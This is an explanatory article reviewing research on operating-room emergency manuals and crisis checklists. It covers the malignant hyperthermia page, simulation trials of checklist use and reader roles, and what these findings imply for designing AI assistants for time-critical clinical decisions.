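# What Emergency Manual Research Teaches About AI Assistants in Time-Critical Clinical Decisions

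## Operating-room crises, emergency manuals and AI assistants

An emergency manual is a set of crisis checklists and prompts, on paper or on a screen, that a hospital keeps where care takes place for clinicians to use during an emergency. Most research on these manuals comes from operating rooms, where a patient under anesthesia can go from stable to dying within minutes. The team has to work out what is wrong while carrying out a long list of actions, some of which nobody present may ever have performed on a real patient. For about two decades, researchers have studied when manuals help these teams and why clinicians often don't use them. Their findings are also useful now that developers are building AI assistants for operating rooms, because an assistant, like a manual, helps patients only if people under pressure consult it, understand it, and notice when it does not fit the case.

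Terms vary between papers. A cognitive aid is any tool that helps people remember or carry out steps during a task, and an emergency manual is a collection of them. The Stanford Anesthesia Cognitive Aid Program, which distributes one of the main manuals for free, prefers "emergency manual" because practicing clinicians often did not understand "cognitive aid", and because the name recalls the emergency section of a pilot's flight manual. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* (Dryver, Olsson de Capretz and colleagues, 2023) uses "crisis checklist" for a single item in such a collection.

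### Why trained clinicians omit steps they know

*Use of a High-Fidelity Patient Simulator to Introduce an Evidence-Based Emergency Manual* (Hacker, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that a hospital performing 10,000 operations a year has 145 critical events, or about one in every seventy operations. At that rate, an anesthesiologist with 500 cases a year would see about seven critical events a year, spread across cardiac arrest, hemorrhage, fire, severe allergic reactions and some twenty other kinds. Some clinicians will never see a given kind, so they never build the pattern recognition that experts normally rely on. Courses make up for this only temporarily. In one study the paper summarizes, 36% fewer anesthesiologists passed a multiple-choice test six months after advanced life support training, and they took a minute longer to deliver the first shock to the heart.

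Researchers measure such lapses by having observers score each critical step, an action that guidelines require in a given crisis, as done or missed. They usually do this in high-fidelity simulation, a staged emergency in a realistic room with a computer-controlled manikin and working monitors. Hacker and colleagues describe another study in which anesthesiologists completed 66.6% of the key tasks across eight simulated crises and nurse anesthetists completed 59.9%.

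Stress can make matters worse. In *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, a research review funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration, Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan (2015) adopted a model in which a demanding situation by itself focuses attention and may even improve performance. But when the situation threatens real harm and the person doubts their ability to manage it, they become anxious, which degrades attention and working memory (the small amount of information a person can hold in mind while using it). Dismukes and colleagues expect the same in almost all experts, including surgical teams. They advise caution because few well-controlled studies have tested expert pilots, and laboratory stressors such as noise or electric shock may not all act in the same way.

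Research on memory is broadly consistent with this. *Mechanisms of Forgetting* reviews studies in which acute stress was generally associated with less accurate recall, even when people had learned the material properly. Gagnon and Wagner describe biased attention as well as impaired retrieval under stress. However, the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the task. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* cites experiments in which people under stress did better on tests of attention.

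A clinician can also recall a step but fail to do it. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Macrae (2018), in *Emergency Manuals*, attribute many such omissions to failures of prospective memory, the memory for things one intends to do. For example, an anesthesiologist may decide to turn off the anesthetic gas, then forget when a nurse asks a question. Such interruptions are frequent in a crisis. A manual is well suited to catching the omissions they cause, and in most simulation studies teams miss fewer steps with one than without. It is less obviously suited to correcting fixation errors, in which a team holds to one view of the problem and ignores evidence against it. Teams generally choose a page based on the diagnosis they already have in mind, so they can follow every step correctly on the wrong page.

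### What a manual contains and where it came from

In 1924 the American surgeon Wayne Babcock wrote that if simple measures brought no instant response, staff should turn to "a fixed emergency routine". He wanted it posted on the wall of every operating room and drilled into every member of staff, as Goldhaber-Fiebert and Macrae recount. A reviewer of the literature told a 2015 workshop of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) that hospitals showed little interest for many years. For decades the only aids available in most operating rooms were cards for cardiac arrest and posters for malignant hyperthermia.

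Aviation had used checklists for 80 years, according to *Emergency Manuals* (Mulroy, 2013), and practiced with them on a scale that hospitals have rarely attempted. Each Apollo 11 astronaut spent more than 100 hours getting to know the onboard checklists, rehearsed simulated emergencies with them, and changed them where they were awkward, according to ASA Monitor (2022).

Anesthesia's emergency manuals grew largely out of a textbook, *Crisis Management in Anesthesiology*, which the Stanford Anesthesia Cognitive Aid Program dates to 1994 and ASA Monitor to 1990. The group around that book helped write aids for the Veterans Affairs hospitals, and some of its members later made pocket cards. The Stanford program tested its present manual by watching teams in hundreds of simulated crises. In October 2012 several developers discussed emergency manuals at the American Society of Anesthesiologists'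 annual meeting, and the following spring they formed the Emergency Manuals Implementation Collaborative (EMIC), which gathers free manuals and training materials. APSF's *Emergency Manuals Implementation Collaborative (EMIC)* puts its community at 500 developers, researchers and users. Stanford Medicine's *Cognitive Aids* reports that more than 50,000 clinicians have downloaded the Stanford manual in English and more than 500,000 have downloaded translations. These figures measure interest and don't show how many of those clinicians have used the manual while treating a patient.

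The Stanford Anesthesia Cognitive Aid Program's *Emergency Manual* (2022) has 26 numbered events in version 4.4, although the program's website still gives the number as 25. Four heart-rhythm emergencies come first, in red, and the rest follow in alphabetical order. Some events are diagnoses, such as anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), while others are findings, such as low blood pressure or low oxygen, for teams that do not yet know the cause. An event typically opens with its signs. A blue box then lists tasks and actions in order of importance, and gray boxes list other diagnoses to consider. The treatment list usually starts with informing the team, calling for help and, in many events, identifying a leader, before it gets to drugs.

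After the events, the book lists eleven teamwork points under the heading of crisis resource management, including calling for help early, distributing the work, and avoiding fixation. It ends with a list of drug infusions and a page for local telephone numbers. The program does not offer the book as a substitute for training or judgment, and it encourages clinicians to depart from the text when the situation calls for it.

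### The malignant hyperthermia page

Malignant hyperthermia is a rare, life-threatening reaction to volatile (inhaled) anesthetics or succinylcholine, a drug that paralyzes muscle. In people with an inherited susceptibility, these drugs set off runaway metabolism in the muscles, which use up oxygen and release carbon dioxide, acid, heat and eventually potassium. Clinicians treat the reaction with dantrolene. The outcome depends on early diagnosis and treatment, according to AAGBI's *Malignant Hyperthermia Crisis* (2011), a guideline for Britain and Ireland. But the onset can be sudden or slow, and a slow onset is easy to miss.

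Event 19 in the Stanford manual covers malignant hyperthermia in two pages. Possible early signs are rising exhaled carbon dioxide, a fast heart rate, fast breathing, acidic blood, a high temperature, a clenched jaw and rigid muscles. Dark urine from muscle breakdown and abnormal heart rhythms, up to cardiac arrest, may come late. Southern Health's hospital poster, *Emergency Therapy for Malignant Hyperthermia*, marks raised temperature as a possible late sign, so a team that waits for a fever because of the condition's name may wait too long.

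Nearly every early sign of malignant hyperthermia has a more common explanation. Anesthesia that is too light speeds up the heart. Exhaled carbon dioxide rises when the ventilator delivers too little air, and also when surgeons inflate the abdomen with that gas for keyhole surgery. A warming blanket can overheat any patient. The page lists ten conditions to rule out, including all of these and rarer ones, such as thyroid storm and serotonin syndrome, that can produce several of the signs at once. A trend or a failed remedy often helps distinguish between them. In an account published by the Stanford program, the physician Brice Gaudilliere thought of malignant hyperthermia when he saw carbon dioxide rising despite increased ventilation, which counts against simple underventilation.

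Once the team suspects it, the work is as follows.

| Task | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Mobilize | Tell everyone, call for help, fetch the cart with dantrolene, consider pausing surgery |
| Remove the triggers | Stop the volatile anesthetic and succinylcholine; keep the same machine and breathing circuit; give 100% oxygen; add charcoal filters if easily available |
| Ventilate | Move as much air per minute as possible without trapping it in the lungs |
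| Give the antidote | Dantrolene, 2.5 mg per kg into a vein, again every 5 minutes until carbon dioxide and rigidity settle and the temperature stops rising |
| Regroup | End the operation if appropriate; switch to an anesthetic or sedative that is not a trigger |
| Treat complications | Lower the potassium; treat abnormal rhythms, avoiding calcium channel blockers; cool the patient if core temperature exceeds 38 °C |
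| Monitor and consult | Send blood tests, watch urine output, call the 24-hour expert hotline |
| Continue care | Move the patient to intensive care and keep giving dantrolene for up to 24 hours, since 20% of cases relapse within 16 hours |

The dose of dantrolene, the antidote, shows how much detail a single line can hold. A 70 kg patient needs 175 mg. That is 3.5 mL from one vial of the concentrated form, or nine vials of the older form, each mixed with 60 mL of sterile water, for a total of more than half a liter. *Malignant Hyperthermia Crisis*, from the American nurse anesthetists' association (AANA), allots three or four people to the mixing, and OpenAnesthesia (2026) recommends practicing it regularly. Some patients need more than 10 mg per kg, which for the same person would mean at least 35 vials of the older form. Few people could reliably produce these numbers from memory, and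 the correct numbers depend on which product the hospital stocks.

Guidance also changes, so a hospital that hangs a manual on the wall has to replace it when it goes out of date. The 2022 page recommends charcoal filters, which clear traces of anesthetic from the breathing circuit, only if they are within easy reach. NYSORA's *Updated guidelines for managing malignant hyperthermia* reports that the 2024 European guideline recommends them routinely in suspected cases.

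### Reading through and sampling

The Stanford manual's designers expected teams to use a page in two ways. A team may complete the actions in order, or it may "sample" the page by looking up one thing, such as a dose or a forgotten step.

Working through the page in order suits a team with people to spare. Usually one member, the reader, reads the manual aloud and checks that steps are done while someone else leads. Anita Honkanen, a pediatric anesthesiologist, describes assigning a reader during a malignant hyperthermia crisis and credits the reader with a calm and unified response. The Stanford program chose to display her account, so it illustrates the method but does not test it. The most urgent actions should come before opening the manual. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Macrae give the example of chest compressions for a patient without a pulse, and would bring in the manual once those first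 actions are under way or enough people are in the room.

Sampling a checklist meets a narrower need than going through all of it. Mulroy describes a case in which a patient convulsed and stopped breathing after an injection of local anesthetic near the shoulder. The anesthesiologist froze, then remembered the checklist on the wall. Someone read it aloud, and the team stopped a colleague from giving a large dose of propofol and gave the fat emulsion that treats the poisoning. Nobody could recall the exact dose of the emulsion, although two people present had rehearsed the same emergency in simulation a month earlier. The team went through the whole checklist, but they could have found the dose by sampling. Sampling probably would not have led them to stop the propofol, because nobody had thought to ask about it.

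Sampling in general has this weakness, because clinicians look up what they know they need, and an omission is something they haven't noticed. Someone who opens the malignant hyperthermia page only for the dantrolene dose may never reach the warning about calcium channel blockers further on.

### Three jobs for an AI assistant

A decision support system is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information, possible diagnoses or recommendations. Some of the newest use a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and writes answers to questions. Many newer LLMs also read images. "AI assistant" can mean any of these systems, and such a system may do three distinct jobs in an emergency.

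One job for an AI assistant is to find vetted guidance. When a clinician names malignant hyperthermia, for example, the system displays the right page, perhaps with the dose calculated for the patient's weight. A scrub nurse interviewed for *Requirement analysis for an AI-based AR assistance system for surgical tools* complained about how long it takes to find the right manual among many, and about having to ask a colleague to turn the pages because sterile hands may not touch them. Those were instrument manuals used outside a crisis, but the obstacles would be no smaller during one. The system can still fetch the wrong page or an outdated one, but people have reviewed the medical content.

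An AI assistant can also warn that a patient is deteriorating. It tracks the monitors and raises an alarm when, for example, exhaled carbon dioxide keeps rising, but it doesn't have to suggest a cause. It can err by raising a false alarm or by failing to warn of a real problem. Clinicians respond to an alarm by checking the patient.

The most ambitious job for an AI assistant is to propose a diagnosis or a treatment. Such a system would, for example, pick malignant hyperthermia out of the ten or so conditions that fit the signs, and recommend dantrolene. A correct proposal identifies which page of the manual to use, which the manual itself cannot do, but a wrong one may start a fixation error or strengthen one that the team has already made. This danger is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine does not flag. Regulators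 and designers usually invoke human oversight as the safeguard, which should mean that a clinician is really able to understand, check, reject and override a proposal in the time available. A glance at the title and the patient may be enough to check a displayed page, but to check a proposed diagnosis the clinician has to weigh the alternatives again, in the same few minutes and under the same stress that made help desirable.

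One product may perform all three functions, and the user may not be able to tell them apart. A clinician who asks an LLM about the dantrolene dose is sampling. The reply could be a passage from a reviewed manual or a sentence the model has just composed, and the two can look alike on the screen.

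## Simulation trials of whether manuals improve crisis care

An AI assistant that only retrieves vetted manual pages can help no more than the pages themselves do, so it is worth knowing how much they help before building one. Most of the evidence comes from simulations in which researchers count missed critical steps, and the better studies randomly assign which teams get the manual. If teams chose for themselves, the most capable teams might be the ones that used it, and researchers would mistake their skill for an effect of the manual.

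### The Boston operating-room trial

The best-known trial, with Alex Arriaga as first author, was published in 2013. Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues describe it in *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery*, their final report to the US agency that funded the work. They wrote twelve crisis checklists, including pages for low blood pressure and low oxygen of unknown cause, and brought 17 operating-room teams from one academic medical center and two community hospitals into a simulator. Some staff had signed up, and the investigators picked others at random from the day's schedule. A stand-in usually played the surgeon.

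The teams went through 106 scenarios, including cardiac arrest, hemorrhage, air embolism (air in the bloodstream) and malignant hyperthermia. Each team managed half of its scenarios with the checklists and half from memory, so differences in skill between teams did not affect the comparison. The investigators also adjusted for practice and tiredness over a long day, which this design does not control for. Three physicians watched the videos and scored 47 key processes as done or missed.

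Teams missed 23% of the steps when working from memory and 6% when using the checklists. That is 17 fewer missed steps per hundred, a relative reduction of about 74%. Both figures matter because a fall from four missed steps per hundred to one would also be a reduction of about three quarters, but would change much less for the patient. After adjustment, the risk of missing a step with checklists was 0.28 times the risk without them (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42, or a reduction of between 58% and 82%).

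Every team did better with the checklists. The benefit appeared in each group of scenarios the investigators analyzed, including cardiac arrests, for which hospital staff train regularly. It looked larger when a real surgeon took part, but there were too few such sessions to rule out chance.

Some teams got better at using the checklists as the day went on, while others started with a checklist but stopped using it partway through the crisis. Participants wanted to know who should read the checklist, who could call for it, and whether to open it at the first sign of trouble or only when the team was stuck. Even so, 97% of participants said they would want the checklist used if they were the patient.

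### Emergency departments and surgical wards

The Boston teams missed fairly few steps even from memory. Dryver, Lundager Forberg and colleagues (2021), in *Medical crisis checklists in the emergency department*, set a harder test in four Swedish emergency departments. They chose eight crises, such as severe asthma, septic shock and two kinds of poisoning, in which the first treatment may fail and the team must move on to drugs it rarely gives. Teams took part during their shifts, in their own resuscitation rooms, and had to find their own equipment. The 41 teams ran 76 simulations. In half of these, a large screen showed the whole team a checklist, and each item opened a window with the drug's dose, its risks and where that department kept it.

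Within 15 minutes, the median team without a checklist had carried out 38.8% of the indicated interventions, compared with 85.7% for the median team with one. Each scenario had about eight such interventions, so these percentages correspond to roughly three and seven interventions.

Physicians ordered the standard first treatment in all but three of the 76 simulations, and the checklist did not delay it. Teams with checklists were clearly ahead only after seven minutes, and after ten minutes the other teams added almost nothing. Twelve simulations without a checklist ended because the team had no further ideas, compared with four simulations with a checklist. Observers also recorded 15 dangerous or inappropriate interventions, 14 of them in simulations without a checklist.

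Teams without a checklist used their usual aids, such as pocketbooks or the internet, in 26 of their 38 simulations. The checklist's advantage did not detectably depend on whether they used these aids. The usual weakness of sampling probably explains this, and an AI assistant that waits for questions may share that weakness, although nobody in this trial used one.

The investigators told every team that the diagnosis would be obvious from the introduction, and they opened the correct checklist themselves. The gain of 47 percentage points therefore estimates the effect of having the correct page in front of the team, without any time or mistakes involved in finding it. Most of the physicians were also still in specialist training and could not call anyone else for help, which may have made the checklist more useful.

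In *Effect of Cognitive Aids on Adherence to Best Practice*, surgical ward teams from four Amsterdam hospitals also improved, though by less. Fifty teams, each with one surgeon and two nurses, managed three patients deteriorating after surgery. The 25 teams with cognitive aids omitted 10% of critical steps, compared with 33% for the 25 teams without them.

### TEMPIST and the most familiar emergency

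*Do cognitive aids reduce error rates in resuscitation team performance?* (Hall, Robertson and colleagues, 2020) reports an Australian trial known as TEMPIST. The researchers divided 75 doctors and nurses from public hospitals in northern New South Wales into 21 groups. Each group faced four emergencies, two with a new handbook and two without: a newborn who needed resuscitation, a child with prolonged seizures, an overdose of tricyclic antidepressants, and a cardiac arrest with ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. The researchers scored 15 tasks in each emergency and counted a task done out of order as an error. When groups worked without the handbook, they could still consult the national guidelines on which it was based.

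The estimated error rate was 38.9% without the handbook and 17.9% with it. This is 21 fewer errors per hundred tasks, or a relative reduction of 54%.

In three of the emergencies, errors fell by 21 to 24 per hundred. In ventricular tachycardia they fell by only 13, from 41 to 28, although it was the one emergency participants had practiced in their regular mandatory training. Hall and colleagues suspect that groups relied on memory instead of following the handbook step by step. Another explanation they mention is that the protocol ran over several pages and some groups found it hard to navigate. The smaller drop could also be due to chance, since the differences between scenarios were not statistically significant. If reliance on memory was the cause, clinicians may be least inclined to read a manual in the emergencies they think they know.

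The size of the TEMPIST effect is less certain than its narrow confidence interval (50% to 58%) suggests. One investigator scored all the recordings, and colleagues rescored only some. All the scorers could see whether the group had the handbook. Their agreement ranged from moderate to substantial. Judging whether a step came in the right order is also more subjective than judging whether it happened.

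### How non-use dilutes the effect

A manual can improve crisis care only if the team opens it. *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids*, a German study by Sellmann, Alchab and colleagues (2022), provides data to quantify this. At intensive care training courses, the researchers divided 520 physicians, mostly in their second or third year of specialist training, into 80 teams. Half the teams received a folder of ten cognitive aids just before the simulation began. Every team then managed three cardiac emergencies, for a total of 240 scenarios with up to eight critical steps each.

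Teams without the folder failed on 60% of the steps. Teams given the folder failed on about 51%, a drop of 9 percentage points and a relative reduction of 15%. This is an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps every team in its assigned group whether or not it opened the folder. The researchers also did a per-protocol analysis, which left out scenarios where the team ignored the folder, chose the wrong aid or needed a tutor to step in. In that analysis, the failure rate with an aid was 43%, which is 17 points lower than without one, a relative reduction of 28%.

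The difference between 9 and 17 arises mostly because teams with the folder often did not use the right aid. Of the 120 scenarios in which a team had the folder, teams used the right aid in 63, used none in 41 and picked the wrong one in 5. The researchers excluded the other 11 from the per-protocol analysis because a tutor had intervened. If an aid prevented 17 failures per hundred steps in the 63 scenarios where teams used the right one, and none in the remaining 57, the average reduction over all 120 would be 17 × 63 ÷ 120, or about 9, which is what Sellmann and colleagues observed. This estimate is rough because it treats a wrong aid as no worse than none.

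A hospital that supplies folders and does little else should expect something closer to the 9. The 17 is closer to the value of using the right aid, but it is less reliable because the teams chose whether to open the folder, and well-organized teams may have been more likely both to open it and to remember the treatment. The same caution applies to the ten groups that worked through an aid from beginning to end and carried out more than 90% of the steps.

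Teams that picked the wrong aid scored worse than teams with no aid. Sellmann and colleagues attribute this mainly to teams misreading the heart rhythm, which led them to the wrong page. However, the scoring rules gave zero points to any team that used the wrong aid, so the low scores don't measure how much harm the page itself did. Teams picked the wrong aid in 5 of the 68 scenarios where they are known to have picked one, even though they had only ten to choose from.

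Afterwards, 94% of participants called the aids helpful. Such approval evidently predicts use poorly. *Impact of critical event checklists on anaesthetist performance* (Siddiqui, Ng and Burrows, 2019) also reported low uptake in simulated pediatric cardiac arrests, even though performance was better when checklists were available.

### A trial that found no clear benefit

Everett, Morgan and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of critical event checklists on medical management and teamwork*, concluded that the checklists improved neither medical management nor teamwork. They studied whole operating-room teams in 56 simulations at a day-surgery facility. According to the trial's registration (Women's College Hospital, *Simulation Team Training and Critical Event Checklist Use*), each team was to manage four scenarios, discuss its performance, and return six to nine months later for four more.

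In the first session, teams carried out 56% of key processes without a checklist and 62% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50). In the later session, they carried out 36% without a checklist and 60% with one (p = 0.04). Teamwork scores were similar with and without a checklist, at 68% without and 69% with one in the first session, and 69% without and 65% with one in the later session.

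The later session's results are hard to reconcile with the conclusion. Performance with a checklist held steady over the months while performance without one dropped by 20 points, as would be expected if the checklist made up for forgetting. But this was the only one of four comparisons to reach significance, and its p-value was well above the 0.0125 threshold set by a standard correction for four comparisons. The main results of the Boston trial survived the same correction. The study was also small. If every team completed all eight scenarios, the 56 simulations involved only seven teams, few enough to miss a real benefit or find a false one. The teamwork result is more consistent, with no sign of improvement in either session.

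There are several possible explanations. Everett and colleagues point out that day-surgery centers lack resources that larger hospitals have, and a checklist cannot supply extra staff or blood. Teams there missed about 40% of key processes even with a checklist, more than the Boston teams missed from memory, although the two trials scored different steps. In an editorial on this research, *Helping experts and expert teams perform under duress*, Marshall (2017) links disappointing results mostly to aids that came without training or had design flaws. Lack of training cannot be the whole explanation, because the Australian groups had only a short introduction to their handbook and still made far fewer errors. Design may matter more. Hall and colleagues cite an experiment with 24 anesthesia teams in which a step-by-step aid for severe allergic reactions led to better teamwork scores than either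 a branching flowchart or no aid.

### Heavier use and better treatment

Before these trials, some of the evidence came from comparing teams that all had an aid but used it to different degrees. Harrison and colleagues (2006), in *Use of Cognitive Aids in a Simulated Anesthetic Crisis*, found that teams that used the aid more tended to treat simulated malignant hyperthermia better.

This fits the trial results, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers did not control how much each team read. A calm team with a sensible division of labor may have someone free to read, and might have treated the patient well anyway. Good care can also lead to more reading, since a team that recognizes malignant hyperthermia early has a reason to consult the page and time to do so, which a team that is still puzzled lacks.

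In *The use of a cognitive aid app supports guideline-conforming cardiopulmonary resuscitations*, Grundgeiger, Hahn and colleagues (2021) found a similar correlation among teams of one emergency physician and one nurse treating a simulated cardiac arrest. Teams that used the tablet app more had higher scores. The researchers had also assigned the app at random, and teams with it outperformed teams without it. This randomized comparison, rather than the correlation, justifies crediting the app with an effect.

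*Evaluation of anesthesiology residents in the diagnosis and control of malignant hyperthermia* later reported a small controlled study of 15 pairs of residents. Pairs with a poster or an app scored higher than pairs with neither. But the control pairs already earned 81% of the technical points, and no pair left out an essential item, so an aid had little room to improve performance.

### Checklists in augmented reality

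Changing the display might make a checklist easier to use. Ebnali Harari, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence*, tested a headset that overlays the checklist on what the wearer sees. Their 24 teams, each including an anesthesiologist and an operating-room nurse, worked with the headset, with a paper booklet and with no checklist. The four crises included malignant hyperthermia.

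Teams missed 29.8% of critical steps with no checklist, 18.3% with paper and 15.1% with the headset. (The abstract misprints the figure for paper as 8.32%, which would make paper look best.) Paper prevented about 11.5 misses per hundred steps, and the headset prevented about three more. The difference between headset and paper only just reached significance (p = 0.048), and Ebnali Harari and colleagues warn that it could be due to chance. In separate analyses, the headset did better than paper in cardiac arrest and in unexplained low blood pressure with low oxygen, but not clearly in air embolism or malignant hyperthermia.

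The headset may also have burdened the anesthesiologists. The researchers used variation in heart rate as an indirect measure of mental load. Among anesthesiologists the reading was highest with the headset, while among nurses it was highest with no checklist. The anesthesiologists may instead have been concentrating harder, and this measure cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The result is relevant to an assistant that displays vetted pages on a screen, although no AI was involved. A better display seems to help a little when people already have the paper version within reach. The German figures suggest that getting teams to consult the right page could help more.

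### Why the gains differ so much

The table restates the main results as steps missed per hundred, so that trials that reported successes can stand beside trials that reported failures.

| Trial setting | Missed without aid | Missed with aid | Fewer missed | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, operating room | 23 | 6 | 17 | 74% |
| Sweden, emergency departments (medians) | 61 | 14 | 47 | 77% |
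| Amsterdam, surgical wards | 33 | 10 | 23 | 70% |
| Australia, emergency care | 39 | 18 | 21 | 54% |
| Germany, all teams as assigned | 60 | 51 | 9 | 15% |
| Day surgery, first session | 44 | 38 | 6 (not significant) | 14% |
| Day surgery, later session | 64 | 40 | 24 | 38% |
| Augmented-reality trial, paper checklist | 30 | 18 | 11–12 | 39% |

These rates are not strictly comparable, because each group of researchers chose its own crises and steps. A trial that scores unfamiliar second-choice drugs will record more misses than one that scores chest compressions. The difference between the two extremes still makes sense. In Sweden, the investigators put the correct page on a screen that the whole team could see. In Germany, the physicians had to decide to open a folder and then choose among ten aids, and they did not use the folder in a third of the scenarios.

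### What simulation leaves out

None of these trials involved real patients. Dryver and colleagues (2021) argue that measuring deaths and complications would be hard, both practically and ethically, because crises are rare and unexpected and the checklist contains treatment that guidelines already recommend. At the rate that Hacker and colleagues cite, a hospital with 10,000 operations a year would see each of some two dozen kinds of crisis only about six times a year. For cardiac arrest in children, *Adherence to guideline recommendations in the management of pediatric cardiac arrest* notes that no study has assessed cognitive aids in real cases.

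Researchers count steps because they have good reason to think the steps help. But scoring each step as done or missed usually gives vital and minor actions the same weight, and late actions as much credit as prompt ones. Researchers cannot convert a reduction of 17 missed steps per hundred into a number of lives saved.

Giving a team a checklist and then scoring it on the items in that checklist is also somewhat circular. Dryver and colleagues (2021) raise this objection themselves and answer that the result could have been different if teams had not needed the checklists or had been unable to use them. The first day-surgery session supports this answer, because a checklist made no clear difference there. The design assumes that the checklist is right, which is reasonable for a page that specialists have reviewed but not for advice that an AI system has just composed. A team scored this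 way would earn points for following the system's advice even when it was wrong. A fair trial would need a separate standard of good care and some cases in which the advice was wrong.

Most of the scenarios also reveal little about misdiagnosis. In the Swedish trial, the physician showed awareness of the diagnosis in all 38 simulations without a checklist, because the investigators had made it obvious. Such results show how well a manual supports treatment once the team knows the diagnosis, but not whether opening a manual helps a team that has the wrong diagnosis or makes it more confident in that diagnosis. *Getting ON-TRAC, a team-centred design study of a reflexivity aid* lists fixation, distraction and choosing the wrong aid among the unwanted effects reported in earlier research.

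Finally, people in a simulator know that an emergency is coming and that someone is recording them, and researchers have often shown them the checklist only minutes before. These conditions should make them more likely to use it than they would be on an ordinary night shift, when the manual may have gone unused for a year. Gawande and colleagues watched participants put the checklists down mid-crisis, and warned that placing them in operating rooms might not be enough to get teams to use them.

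## Experiments on giving one person the job of reading the manual aloud

In the German trial, teams ignored the folder in about a third of the scenarios, and in the Boston trial some teams put the checklist down partway through the crisis. Making one person responsible for the manual might prevent both. Burden, Carr and colleagues (2012), in *Does every code need a "reader?"*, tried this in a pilot study with trainee doctors. ("Code" is American hospital slang for a resuscitation.)

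### A medical student with a script

The trainees were residents in anesthesiology and obstetrics who had gone over the cognitive aids in an earlier lecture. The researchers left copies on the resuscitation carts. Each of the 31 simulated crises was either malignant hyperthermia or a cardiac arrest in an obstetric patient. The rest of the emergency team worked for the researchers: two anesthesiologists, two critical care nurses, and a medical student who served as the reader. The student was to step in only if the trainee failed to manage the crisis, first by prompting the trainee to use the aid and then, if the trainee still failed, by reading it aloud.

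Few trainees used the aid before the student stepped in. In the cardiac arrests, 22% of the anesthesiology residents and 31% of the obstetrics residents used it, and none of them completed every critical step. Only anesthesiology residents faced malignant hyperthermia, and 33% used the aid. All of these residents made the right diagnosis and gave dantrolene, after an average of 7.3 minutes, but they skipped other critical steps. By then the simulated temperature averaged 41.5 °C, well above the 38 °C at which a team following the Stanford page would start cooling the patient. After the student stepped in, the teams completed every critical action in both crises.

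In the malignant hyperthermia scenarios, the residents already knew the diagnosis and had given the antidote. Their remaining errors were omissions, which reading a list aloud should prevent. The scenarios offer no evidence on whether someone reading the manual aloud can help a leader who has the wrong diagnosis.

The study's design made the perfect score likely. Burden and colleagues compared the same trainees before and after the reader stepped in, with no control group, so a step that a trainee took late counts in the reader's favor even if the trainee was about to take it anyway. Extra time probably explains only part of the gain, since teams without a checklist in the Swedish trial did almost nothing new after ten minutes, though those were different crises and different teams. The student also had a script that specified when to interrupt, and four professionals stood ready to carry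 out whatever the student read. On a real night shift, the reader has to judge whether the leader is struggling, and there may be nobody free to do the next item.

A stronger experiment would randomly give some trainees a reader and others a helper without the manual, and let both groups continue for the same time. It would also test the reminder separately from the reading, because applying one after the other does not allow a fair comparison. If a reminder is enough, the hospital does not need to spare a person to read. The study leads Goldhaber-Fiebert and Macrae to ask how to train teams to open the manual and appoint a reader themselves. The pilot does make it plausible that the reader need not be senior, since a medical student did the job.

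### Student teams that chose their own reader

In *A simulation-based pilot study of crisis checklists in the emergency department* (Knoche, Busche and colleagues, 2021), each team chose its own leader and reader before the session. Six teams of four medical students at a German university each managed four cardiac emergencies, two with a booklet of four checklists and two without. Ten of the 24 students had worked as paramedics, while eleven had never taken part in a real resuscitation. Five teams made their most experienced member the leader, and one made that person the reader.

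With the booklet, teams stabilized the patient and named the diagnosis within eight minutes in 8 of 12 sequences, compared with 2 of 12 without it. They also earned 82% of the points for key processes, compared with 56%. Without the booklet, the reader worked as an ordinary team member, so teams of four did better with one person reading from the booklet than with all four working from memory. But every sequence with the booklet also had a reader, so the pilot cannot separate the reader's contribution from the booklet's.

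Nobody told the teams which of the four checklists applied. The reader chose the right one in 11 of the 12 sequences. In the other, the reader started with the wrong checklist and switched to the right one after 161 seconds, a third of the time available. One mistake is too few to estimate an error rate, but the proportion is similar to the 5 in 68 from the German intensive care trial. In both studies, choosing correctly depended on identifying the heart rhythm, which a reader looking at a booklet may leave to someone else. No reader passed the booklet to a teammate, and only one put it down, for 73 seconds.

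The cardiac arrest checklists did not improve chest compressions. They displayed the target depth and rate in color, but compressions averaged 45 mm deep with a checklist and 48 mm without one, both short of the 50 mm minimum. The students' previous experience mattered more than the checklist. A reader can get someone to start compressions, but someone has to watch the person doing them to make sure they are deep enough.

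### Taking work off the leader

One likely benefit of having a reader is that the leader can keep both hands free and watch the patient and the monitors. *Design and Implementation of Airway Response Teams* recommends that the leader of an emergency airway team do no hands-on clinical work, in order to concentrate on the team and the plan. Holding a manual and searching it for the right line would distract the leader in a similar way.

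The best experimental support for this idea comes from a trial of nursing team leaders that did not involve reading aloud. *Cardiac Arrest Nurse Leadership (CANLEAD) trial*, by Pallas, Smiles and Zhang, randomly assigned teams in two Australian emergency departments to work either in their usual roles or with a designated nursing leader alongside the medical one. The 120 participants each took part in one of 20 simulated cardiac arrests. Medical leaders rated their workload about 22% lower with a nursing leader (238) than without one (306).

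Teams with a nursing leader were also faster. They applied the defibrillator after 23.5 seconds instead of 59, corrected ineffective compressions after 7.5 seconds instead of 14, and addressed reversible causes of the arrest after 107 seconds instead of 210. The last result is the most relevant to having someone read the manual aloud, because a leader busy with routine tasks may neglect to look for a cause. The trial supports dividing the leader's work, but a nursing leader can also notice poor compressions and order a correction, so someone who only reads the manual might provide much less relief.

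The other proposed benefits have less evidence. One is that reading aloud gives everyone the same plan, so the nurse fetching the cart knows that a colleague is already preparing the drug. In Stanford Health Care's *Doing It Right When It Matters* (2018), the anesthesiologist Sara Goldhaber-Fiebert describes the team as literally "on the same page". This is plausible, but checklists did not raise teamwork scores in the day-surgery trial.

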